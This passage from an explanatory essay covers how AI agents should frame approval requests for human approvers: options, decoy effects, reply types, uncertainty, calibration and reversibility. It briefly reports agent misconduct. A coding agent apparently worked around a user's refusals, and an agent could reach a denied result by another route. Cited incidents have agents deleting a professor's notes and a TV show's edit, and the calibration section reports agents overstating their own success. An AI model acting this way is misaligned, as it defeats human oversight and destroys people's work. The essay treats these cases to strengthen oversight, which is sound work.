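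Similar shifts appeared among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding who should have surgery first, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament. Legislators offered a second hospital to close were more likely to close neither, according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

Later studies of physicians have not agreed:

| Study and case | Physicians | Chose a suggested drug when offered one | Chose a suggested drug when offered more |
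|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, hip | 287 | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray, osteoarthritis | 192 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues, hip | 402 | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Altinger and colleagues, back pain | 402 | 30.5% | 56.4% |

*Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (Roswarski and Murray, 2006) reports a survey of 192 physicians affiliated with a medical centre in Indiana. It found no overall difference in how often physicians put off prescribing when they had two drugs to choose from rather than one. Among physicians who didn't supervise students, however, 63% put off prescribing when they had two drugs, compared with 33.3% when they had one. Supervisors showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Neither result is strong, because the physicians were split into four groups.

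The most recent of the three studies, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), found the reverse of the 1995 effect. In this randomised trial, 402 American physicians each decided two cases online. One was an updated version of the 1995 hip case. In the other, a back-pain case, the physician had started to order an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Over both cases, physicians abandoned the current plan in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

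Random clicking doesn't explain this. A physician who picked at random would leave the current plan 50% of the time with one alternative, 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four. In the back-pain case, the actual share rose from 30.5% with one alternative to 55.2% with two, then barely changed, at 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four.

Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians grouped the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and took the number of anti-inflammatories as a hint about what to prescribe. That is plausible for the back-pain case, where the alert already implied a recommendation. The hip case is harder to explain because it is so close to the original. Doctors may know more about treating hips than they did thirty years ago. Physicians in the trial were also told to assume that the options cost the same and that there was no single right answer. This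 probably made it easier to pick one of two similar drugs, which should weaken the 1995 effect if the difficulty of choosing caused it.

The trial also has a weakness. Women made up 58% of the physicians offered one alternative and 41% of the rest. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that large, and the analysis did not adjust for it. The older effect also appears in *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions*, which describes scenarios given to 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. In all three groups, people chose a given option more often when it appeared with two alternatives than with only one of them.

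So nobody can say in general whether extra options push people towards the current plan or away from it. For an approval request, the direction matters less than the cause, which in most of these experiments was a near-duplicate option. Adding one changed how many people acted at all, although a second, similar drug is hardly a reason to start treatment or to withhold it. Agents should therefore merge near-duplicates. If the snapshots could go to either of two archive services at about the same price, the request should contain one option called "archive" and name the service in the details.

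The agent has to group options evenly, because grouping can also steer people. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tannenbaum and colleagues listed aggressive treatments together on one line and the preferred treatments separately. Physicians became 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment. Similarly, an agent that listed three ways of deleting the snapshots but put archiving on one line would make the approver more likely to choose deletion.

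After merging, the request should keep any option that would be best under some believable estimate of the costs and risks, plus whatever will happen if nobody acts. At noon, deletion is cheapest if the chance of a hold is below 0.0225%, and archiving is cheapest above that. Doing nothing is never cheapest while archiving is possible, but it stays as the default, which makes three options. Anthropic's tool that lets its Claude models ask users clarifying questions allows two to four options per question, and its documentation recommends adding a box for a free-text answer. Such a box would suit an approval request too, since the agent may have missed the best option.

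### When a poor option steers the choice

Adding an option that nobody would pick can change which of the other options people choose. In one version, which psychologists call the attraction effect, the added option is a decoy that is worse than one option (the target) in every way but better than another (the competitor) in at least one. More people then choose the target.

*Are More Options Always Better?* (Schwartz and Chapman, 1999) reports a study in which 40 internal-medicine residents read cases of depression, sinusitis and vaginitis and chose a drug for each. Some versions offered two drugs, and others added a third that was inferior in every way to one of the two. When the third drug was listed, the residents more often chose the one it was inferior to.

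Researchers disagree about how widely the effect applies. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) reports 19 studies that used realistic products with at least one feature people could see or experience directly. It concludes that the effect appears only when numbers represent the features. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also notes that recent research has cast doubt on the effect's scope. The effect could still influence approvers when a request presents costs, hours and probabilities in a table, because those features are shown as numbers.

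The agent that drafts the table may be subject to the same effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates, though not for every occupation. Newer models may behave differently.

In the running case, a decoy for deletion could look harmless. Suppose the request added a fourth option, having a technician delete the snapshots by hand, which would take an hour, cost $60 and carry the same 2% risk. This is slower and more expensive than letting the agent delete them, but cheaper than archiving. It makes the agent's free two-minute deletion look more attractive, although the comparison between that deletion and archiving hasn't changed.

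Software can catch such options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every row of the table and better on at least one, and a program can flag every dominated option. It would flag the deletion by hand. It might also flag doing nothing, which costs more than archiving whether or not a hold exists. Since doing nothing is also better than deletion if there is a hold, it has the structure of a decoy for archiving. Unlike a decoy, though, it describes what will happen if everyone ignores the request, and leaving it out would hide that. Putting it under a separate heading, "If nobody acts", should make people read it as the baseline.

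A check for dominated options will miss the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it sits between two extremes. Suppose the agent also offered to delete every snapshot more than a week old. No other option dominates this one, because it would free the most space, but it would make deleting only the twelve snapshots from 2024 look moderate. To spot this, the approver can ask whether the task needs what the extreme option offers. Here, deleting the twelve snapshots already frees enough space to keep the database running.

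The approver can also protect themselves by comparing options in pairs. In the Stanford release, Redelmeier advised doctors to identify their second choice and check that their first is better. *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* recommends considering each option on its own before comparing any of them. In the running case, the approver should compare deletion with archiving. If their preference between those two changes when a third option appears, they should ask what new fact they learned from it.

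### Replies beyond yes and no

When a request names several options, the approver needs a way to choose among them, and sometimes to give an answer that isn't listed. Most products offer less. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Some offered only allow and deny. The most common addition was a button such as "always allow", which applies the answer to later requests too. That button changes what the agent is authorized to do, which is a larger decision than the current request, and doesn't help the approver answer that request. Only a few systems let people edit the action or attach comments.

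A fuller set of replies for the running case might be:

| Reply | Example | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option | "Archive the snapshots." | Carries out that option and nothing else |
| Edit | "Archive them, but keep them in the EU." | Shows the changed action and its effect, then waits for a yes |
| Ask for a check | "Ask the legal department, and come back to me by 4." | Makes the check and sends an updated request |
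| Approve part | "Yes to the 12 from 2024, no to last night's." | Carries out only the approved part |
| Refuse this action | "Don't run this command." | Looks for another way and asks again if it is outside the mandate |
| Rule out the approach | "Do nothing that destroys the 2024 data." | Drops every plan with that result |

The case for these replies rests on interviews, existing products and reasoning about the decision. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment could only approve or deny, so we can't tell from their error rates whether more options would help.

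Editing is useful when the action is nearly right. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, advises reviewers to keep their edits small, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and perhaps carry out the action several times. An edit can also change the consequence that the approver has already read, so the software should work out the consequence again and show it before anything runs.

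The value of a check depends on the company's other options. Suppose the legal department could confirm whether a hold exists. At noon, the best choice without an answer is archiving, for $90. With an answer, the company would delete at no cost in 98% of cases and archive in the other 2%, for an average cost of $1.80. The answer saves about $88, so an approver shouldn't spend an hour chasing it. At 3 p.m., when archiving is no longer possible, the best choice without an answer is deletion, at an expected cost of $8,000. With an answer, the company would delete in 98% of cases and accept the $20,000 outage in the other 2%, for an average cost of $400. The same answer is now worth $7,600. A request for a check should always include a time limit, because options expire while the agent waits.

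Approving part of a request works only if the parts are independent, so steps that depend on each other belong together as one option. LangChain's software requires a separate decision on each pending action, which suits a list of unrelated files. But archiving means copying the snapshots and then deleting the originals. An approver who refused the copy to save $90 and approved the deletion would destroy the data.

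The agent also has to be able to tell that its action was refused. LangChain provides a separate reply type for answering an agent's questions and warns developers not to use it to deny an action, because the software treats the reply as a successful result. An agent that received "leave the snapshots alone" this way could continue as though it had deleted them. In Anthropic's system, a refusal can include a reason, which the model receives and may use to adjust its plan.

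It is harder to convey how far a refusal extends. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limit they had meant to set. Pochampally found that models never took an action after it was denied, but this finding doesn't cover other ways of reaching the same result.

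When an approver refuses an action, the agent is supposed to look for another way, and often the approver wants it to. If someone refuses the deletion, the agent should propose archiving next. But it could also shorten the storage system's retention period for snapshots, and the system would then delete the same twelve automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let people distinguish between refusing a particular action and refusing its result. Its example is the difference between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding any action that requires the password.

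The approver can express the broader refusal most clearly by naming the result to avoid, as in "Do nothing that destroys the 2024 data", because a list of forbidden commands will always leave some out. The consequence statement already contains the wording, so the request can offer it as a ready-made reply. The system should then add that limit to the mandate for the rest of the task, so that it still applies if the agent changes its plan.

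## Stating what is uncertain

So far the running case has depended on one uncertain number, the agent's estimate of a 2% chance that a legal hold covers the snapshots. To use it, the approver needs to know exactly which event it refers to, where the agent got it, and whether someone could find out for certain. A request that gave only "Confidence: 90%" would leave all of this out, and the 90% could combine several different doubts.

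### Three doubts behind one score

An agent can be wrong about the facts, what the user wants, or what its action will cause. The request needs a separate sentence for each doubt, because a different person or record can settle each one.

| Doubt | How the request could put it | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts right? | "I could not confirm whether a legal hold covers these snapshots." | The legal department, from its list of holds |
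| Has the agent understood the instruction? | "I have taken 'keep the orders database running' to rule out even a short planned outage." | The person who gave the instruction |
| What will the action cause? | "Archiving should take about four hours. The last 40 jobs took between 3 h 40 min and 4 h 20 min." | The record of earlier jobs, in part |

Somebody can look up whether a legal hold exists, but not how long this afternoon's archive job will take. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, likewise distinguish uncertainty about the past or present, which better information could remove, from uncertainty about the future. When the agent is unsure about an action's effects, it can report how similar actions went, but some doubt will remain until the action is over. When it is unsure about the instruction,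 and the answer could change which action it proposes, it should ask before it sends the request.

A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "find me a shirt", which may report low confidence because many shirts match or because the user never gave a size. Matsnev had agents rate two things separately at every step, their confidence in the action and how incomplete the request seemed, and made them ask a question whenever the request seemed too incomplete. Half of the test tasks lacked a detail. On simulated household tasks, splitting the score improved the detection of incomplete requests by 73% on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and needless questions. Detection was still patchy, with GPT-5.1 asking questions in roughly 48% of the incomplete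 household tasks and only about 10% of the incomplete shopping tasks.

The extra scores also seemed to distract the agents. Their average success rate fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with split scores, which Matsnev attributes to spreading limited reasoning over more tasks. An agent should probably sort its doubts only when it prepares a request.

Most missing information is not something the user knows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer service. Facts about the world, such as the state of a booking, accounted for 89.1% of the cases, and the user's wishes for 10.9%. To tell the two apart, their system lists several interpretations of the user's goal and works out what the agent would do under each. Let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions under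 K interpretations, p̄ their average, and H the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)] + average of H(p_k).

The bracket measures how much the interpretations disagree about what to do, which the user has to settle. The last term measures the doubt that would remain if the agent knew the goal, which has to be addressed by checking the facts. Suppose the agent would certainly archive under one interpretation and certainly delete under another. The last term is then zero, and only the user can help. If the agent were equally likely to archive or delete under both interpretations, the bracket would be zero, and asking the user what they want would not help. When both terms are high, the system asks the user first, because the goal may determine which facts are worth checking.

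### Words, percentages, ranges and frequencies

Once the agent has identified a doubt, it has to state how large the doubt is. Readers attach very different numbers to a phrase like "very unlikely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences based on the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel and asked what probability the panel meant by each term. The panel defines "very unlikely" as below 10%. The median estimate was 33% among participants who saw only the words, although about half of them could open the panel's definitions with a click, and 17% among those who saw a numerical range beside each term. Across four terms, adding the ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

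Some of the misreading may come from the wording of the sentences. Budescu and colleagues had reworded one of the three "very unlikely" sentences as a double negative, and anyone who read it backwards would have raised their own average a lot. But even a milder misreading would matter to an approver. At 3 p.m., when deletion and waiting are the only options left, a 2% risk is below the 5% approval threshold and a 17% risk is far above it.

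Budescu and colleagues also advise writers to define the event before giving its probability. For example, "a 2% chance that a legal hold covers any of these 12 snapshots" identifies the event, whereas "a 2% chance of a problem" could refer to a legal hold, a failed command or an angry customer.

An organisation can also fix the meaning of its words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, does this for American intelligence analysts. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

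| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A fixed vocabulary helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to the climate panel. The directive's bands are also too coarse for the running case. The lowest band goes down only to 1%, which is 44 times the threshold for deleting the snapshots instead of archiving them. At noon, an agent that followed the directive could correctly report "almost no chance" of a legal hold while proposing a deletion that the approver should refuse. Some of the scale's intended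 users also dislike it. One practitioner, writing in the security news site The Cipher Brief, calls it "restrictive and cumbersome" and doubts that analysts often consult it.

Two of the directive's other rules suit approval requests better. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty, and they must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that a hold is unlikely" is hard to interpret, and it is clearer to write "The chance of a hold is about 2%. That figure is based on three cases."

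If a request describes a probability in words, it should also give the number, and "a small chance (2%)" may be better than "unlikely (2%)". In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that readers thought scientists agreed less when a probability was described with a negative term such as "unlikely" than with a positive term such as "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*).

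Designers may worry that people will distrust an agent that admits uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust, using news-style texts. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 when it added a numerical range, and 3.51 when it added a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Pooling four experiments, they found that ranges reduced trust slightly and such sentences reduced it much more. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't notice it. In an experiment with 1,531 readers of the *BBC News* website, people who saw a range in the article considered the number less certain but did not trust it less.

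However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes research in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range. An approval request shouldn't aim for trust, since an approver should trust an uncertain number less. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range barely changed how uncertain the number seemed. They suspect that readers couldn't tell whether a given range was wide or narrow. A request can solve this by putting the approval threshold next to the range.

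A frequency can show both the size of a risk and how much evidence there is for it. Suppose the agent's 2% comes from a company audit that found holds on 3 of 150 data sets of a similar age. Writing "3 of 150" lets the approver see how thin the evidence is. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. That whole range is above the archiving threshold of 0.0225%, so archiving is the best choice at noon for any rate within it. But the range includes 5%, so after 2 p.m. the same evidence doesn't settle whether to delete or wait. Naming the cases also helps the approver judge whether they resemble this one, since order records may be more likely than most data to matter in a lawsuit. The agent should give a frequency only if it has real cases to count, because a guess written as "2 in 100" would look like a count of real cases.

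### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right. Suppose an agent has sent 200 requests, each stating the chance that the action will go as described. It stated 90% on 100 of them, and 75 of those actions went as described. It stated 60% on the other 100, and 55 went as described. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points, or 0.10.

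An agent can be well calibrated without helping the approver. If it had stated 65% on all 200 requests, its calibration would have been perfect, because 130 of them went as described, but the approver would not have known which ones to examine closely. The ability to tell successes from failures is called discrimination. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent that used two different numbers scores 0.61, and the one that always stated 65% scores 0.5.

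Small risks are the hardest to calibrate. If an agent states a 2% risk on 100 requests and the true risk is 5%, there is about a 12% chance that two or fewer go wrong, so a company could take a long time to discover that its agent understates rare harms. For a risk like the legal hold, evidence about the event itself, such as the audit, is more useful than the agent's track record.

### How well agents predict their own success

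Recent measurements show that agents overestimate themselves, often by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software problems, then had the same model review each finished solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device.

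| Model | When it gave the estimate | Overestimate, in percentage points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 38 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 55 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 34 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the work | 13 and 15 on two benchmarks | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Tmax-9B | Before the work | 22 and 24 | Suvarna and colleagues |
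| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the work | 38 and 41 | Suvarna and colleagues |

The reviewing models in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were also poor at telling good solutions from bad ones, with discrimination scores between 0.51 and 0.58. Telling them to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points but roughly doubled the cost of each review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Rescaling the original estimates to fit known results would have corrected them better.

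Approval requests usually arrive partway through a task, which is a bad time to ask an agent how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step while researching difficult questions. At the final step, discrimination (how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones) averaged 0.85. Halfway through it was no better than 0.60, and it was still below 0.70 when 90% of the work was done. The agents often switched to a new line of search, so their early confidence referred to plans they later dropped. The high final score may not carry over to other work, since the models that reviewed finished software did poorly.

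No standard discount would fix these numbers, because the size of the error differs between models and its direction depends on the question. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a task would take them, and the agents were mostly too pessimistic, predicting more time than they needed. Training may help more than a discount. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on the actual outcomes of its tasks, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise tasks that it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

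A request should therefore not include an agent's bare percentage for its own success. If an agent wrote "98% safe" and was overconfident by 13 points, like the best model in the table, the real risk would be 15%, three times the threshold for choosing deletion over waiting. These experiments measured success on whole tasks, so they can't show how accurate an agent would be about one specific event, such as a legal hold. A request can include an estimate of that kind if it names the event and gives the evidence. Matsnev argues that self-reported scores can rank cases even when they are poor probabilities, so a company could use them, without showing them to the approver, to decide which requests to review more closely.

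### What readers infer from an explanation

Approvers form an impression of how sure the agent is even when the request leaves out the percentage. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that impression with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They compared each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, with the confidence of people who had read only its explanation.

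People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence,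 people's judgments were better calibrated and more discriminating.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. Length affects readers, so its effect is more likely to have lasted. Better signals of doubt didn't improve the participants' own answers, probably because few participants knew the subjects well enough to correct the model. An approver, though, can refuse or ask for a check without knowing the answer. The agent should state its doubt before any explanation and keep the explanation short.

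### When a further check is worth its cost

Some doubts are easy to remove, but not all are worth removing. Decision theorists judge whether a doubt is worth removing by the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to agents' questions. A question's value is the expected result of deciding after the answer minus the expected result of deciding now. The agent should ask only if that value exceeds the burden of asking.

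Knowing for certain whether a hold exists is worth about $88 at noon and $7,600 at 3 p.m., because an answer has value only when it changes the approver's choice. While archiving is possible, only learning that there is no hold would change that choice, saving $90 (0.98 × $90 = $88.20). After 2 p.m., when archiving is no longer possible, only learning that there is a hold would change it, saving $380,000 (0.02 × $380,000 = $7,600).

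Both figures are upper limits, because most checks are imperfect. Suppose the agent could search the company's email for hold notices, and the search would find nine holds in ten with no false alarms. After 2 p.m., the search would be worth nine-tenths of $7,600, or $6,840. At noon it would be worth nothing, because finding no notice would lower the chance of a hold only from 2% to about 0.2%. That is still nine times the archiving threshold, so the approver would archive either way. To be useful at noon, the search would have to find about 99 holds in 100.

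A certain answer is worth the most when the probability is at the threshold, where the decision is closest. If the only options left are deleting and waiting, its value peaks at $19,000, when the chance of a hold is 5%. Even at 0.4%, the bottom of the audit's range, it is worth about $1,500. The approver therefore doesn't need a precise estimate to see that calling the legal department is worthwhile.

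A check can also take so long that a better option is lost. Suppose the approver asks the legal department at 1:30 whether there is a hold and gets a perfectly reliable answer at 2:30, when it is too late to archive. The approver will then delete if there is no hold and accept the outage if there is one, at an expected cost of 0.02 × $20,000 = $400. Archiving at 1:30 would have cost $90, so waiting would cost the company $310 more on average, even if the answer itself were free.

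### What to write in the field

The field for uncertainty should give the doubt that could change the decision, its size, its basis, and the cheapest way to settle it. To find that doubt, the agent can take each thing it is unsure about and work out whether any plausible answer would make a different option best. Other facts it could not confirm still belong in the request, marked as unconfirmed, but they need only a line. If the approver in the running case opened the request at 3 p.m., the field could look like this:

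| Part | Text the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Whether a legal hold covers any of the 12 snapshots |
| Size | About 2%, but anything from 0.4% to 5.7% would fit the evidence. Deleting costs less than waiting, on average, if the chance is below 5%. |
| Basis | A company audit found holds on 3 of 150 data sets of a similar age. |
| Cheapest way to settle it | Call the legal department, which keeps the list of holds. An answer is useful until 5:45 p.m. |

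At noon, the agent would state the same doubt and the same basis for it, but its advice about settling the doubt would change: "Archiving has a lower expected cost than deleting unless the chance of a hold is below 0.0225%, so you can archive without calling anyone."

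## Stating what can be undone

In the running case, the right decision depends on whether anyone can recover the deleted snapshots. An approval request therefore has to describe the action's reversibility: how fully and how quickly someone can undo its effects, at what cost, and until when. Calling the action "reversible" doesn't give the approver these details.

### Five questions instead of a label

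The request should state what can be restored, who can restore it, how quickly, at what cost, and until when. These details vary widely with the action the agent proposes.

| Action | What comes back | Who can restore it | How fast | At what cost | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has an untested backup | Unknown; at best, the last version backed up | Whoever controls the backup | Unknown | Any work done since the last backup | Until a newer backup overwrites it |
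| Send an email | Nothing, once someone has read it | Nobody; the sender can only send a correction | Minutes, for a correction | Whatever the reader does with the contents | A few seconds, if the mail program delays sending |
| Publish a password | Protection of the account, but not secrecy | The account's owner, by changing the password | Minutes, or days if many programs use it | The work of changing it, plus any misuse before then | Until someone uses it |
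| Make a payment | The money, if the recipient or a bank returns it | The recipient or a bank | Often days | Fees and staff time | The deadline for disputes, if there is one |
| Give someone access to a folder | The old setting | An administrator | Minutes | Very little | Until that person copies the files |

Who can restore something matters because an agent that can reach a backup may also be able to delete it. A backup is therefore safest when a person or service outside the agent's control holds it. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a task to renumber pages, and that the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

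How quickly an action can be undone matters when there is a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. Even if the editors can cut the season again, they can't do it in the few weeks before release.

Sending an email or leaking a password cannot be fully undone, because other people may already have read it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, the agent or person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Changing a leaked password limits the harm by making the old one useless, but an agent that publishes a patient's diagnosis cannot limit the harm this way.

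Whether a payment can be undone depends on the payment method. A bank may be able to reverse a card payment, but usually nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer unless the recipient agrees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, counted 46 published programs that let agents make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency.

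### Undo commands that lose other work

An undo command can restore less than the approver expects, or destroy something else. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work with an agent. The mechanism fully recovered the work in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45; the other 10 outcomes were unclear. Rollback, which returns files to an earlier state, fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. When one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes. In another product, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it.

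For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was posts on GitHub's issue pages, where people mostly write when something breaks, so these numbers are not failure rates. They do show that knowing an undo command exists is little help in predicting what a person will get back.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced one of these failures under controlled conditions. They had a tool edit a file, made a legitimate edit afterwards, and then restored a copy saved before the tool's edit. The later edit disappeared in all eight tests. A method that merged the changes kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In a database, removing a table that the tool had created also deleted a row added to it later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

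Undoing an action can do more harm as people build on it. If an agent changes a price list at nine and sales staff update it all morning, then at noon restoring the version from before the agent's change also deletes the staff's updates. The request should warn the approver that a rollback may be safe for only a short time, perhaps an hour.

### Waiting can also be irreversible

Refusing or postponing an action can cause harm that can't be undone, even when it feels safe, so the request should also answer the five questions for doing nothing. In the running case, if the company does nothing, after 2 p.m. it is too late to archive in time, and at 6 p.m. the database stops. An administrator can free some space and restart it, but customers who tried to order that evening may have bought elsewhere.

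There is still a good reason to favour options that leave more choices open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. Suppose a government has to decide whether to develop a wild valley. Nobody can restore the valley once it is developed, but the government can preserve it now and still develop it later. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has extra value because the government can act on what it learns. A comparison that uses only today's average estimates leaves that value out. The argument applies even to someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

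A variant of the running case shows how large this value can be. Suppose the $90 archiving fee covers the move and one month of storage, and keeping the snapshots permanently would cost another $8,910, for a total of $9,000. If the company had to choose now between deleting the snapshots and keeping them permanently, deletion would look cheaper, with an expected cost of 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000.

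Now suppose the legal department will find out within the month whether a hold exists. The company can archive the snapshots today and decide then. There is a 98% chance that no hold exists, in which case it deletes them and pays nothing more. There is a 2% chance of a hold, in which case it pays the remaining $8,910. The expected cost is

$90 + 0.02 × $8,910 = $268.20.

| Plan | Cost if no hold applies | Cost if a hold applies | Expected cost at 2% |
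|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $0 | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Keep for good | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Archive now and decide within the month | $90 | $9,000 | $268 |

The approval threshold also depends on the alternative to deletion. If the alternative is keeping the snapshots for good, the threshold is 9,000 / 400,000, or 2.25%, so the approver can accept a 2% risk. If the alternative is archiving them and deciding later, a harmless deletion saves $90 and a harmful one costs a net $391,000. The threshold is then 90 / 391,090, or about 0.023%, and the approver should refuse a deletion with a 2% risk.

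The argument fails if nobody will learn anything during the month. The company would then spend $90 on archiving the snapshots and still delete them at the same expected cost of $8,000. But a definite answer within the month would reduce the expected cost of archiving from $8,090 to $268, a saving of about $7,822. Archiving is therefore worth its $90 if the chance of getting that answer is above about 1.2%.

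The argument for waiting also fails if keeping the snapshots costs too much. If the first month of storage cost $8,000, deleting them at once would be cheaper than waiting, even if an answer were guaranteed. And if someone could fully and cheaply restore the snapshots after deletion, deleting them would not rule out any later choice.

The argument for keeping options open is least clear when every choice has an effect that can't be undone. After 2 p.m. in the running case, deletion destroys the data and waiting loses the evening's orders, so the approver can't rely on a rule like "prefer the reversible option" and has to compare the losses. Sometimes acting is also the only way to learn, as when a company releases a change to 1% of its customers to see whether it works. An agent that recommends keeping an option open should therefore state what someone expects to learn and by when. To justify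 archiving the snapshots, for example, it should write "The legal department will check its list of holds by Friday" rather than "we may know more later."

### Labels on tools

Developers can label tools in advance to show which ones an agent should pause before using. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which programs called servers offer tools to agents. A server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

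| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and not only add to them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Calling the tool again with the same details is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with systems or people outside a closed set | Yes |

The "idempotent" hint, which marks an action as safe to repeat, matters because an action can succeed while the agent receives an error. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again will pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that software check whether the action has already taken effect before the agent retries. For an action that isn't safe to repeat, the request should state what the agent will do if it gets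 no confirmation, because the approver is agreeing to the action happening once.

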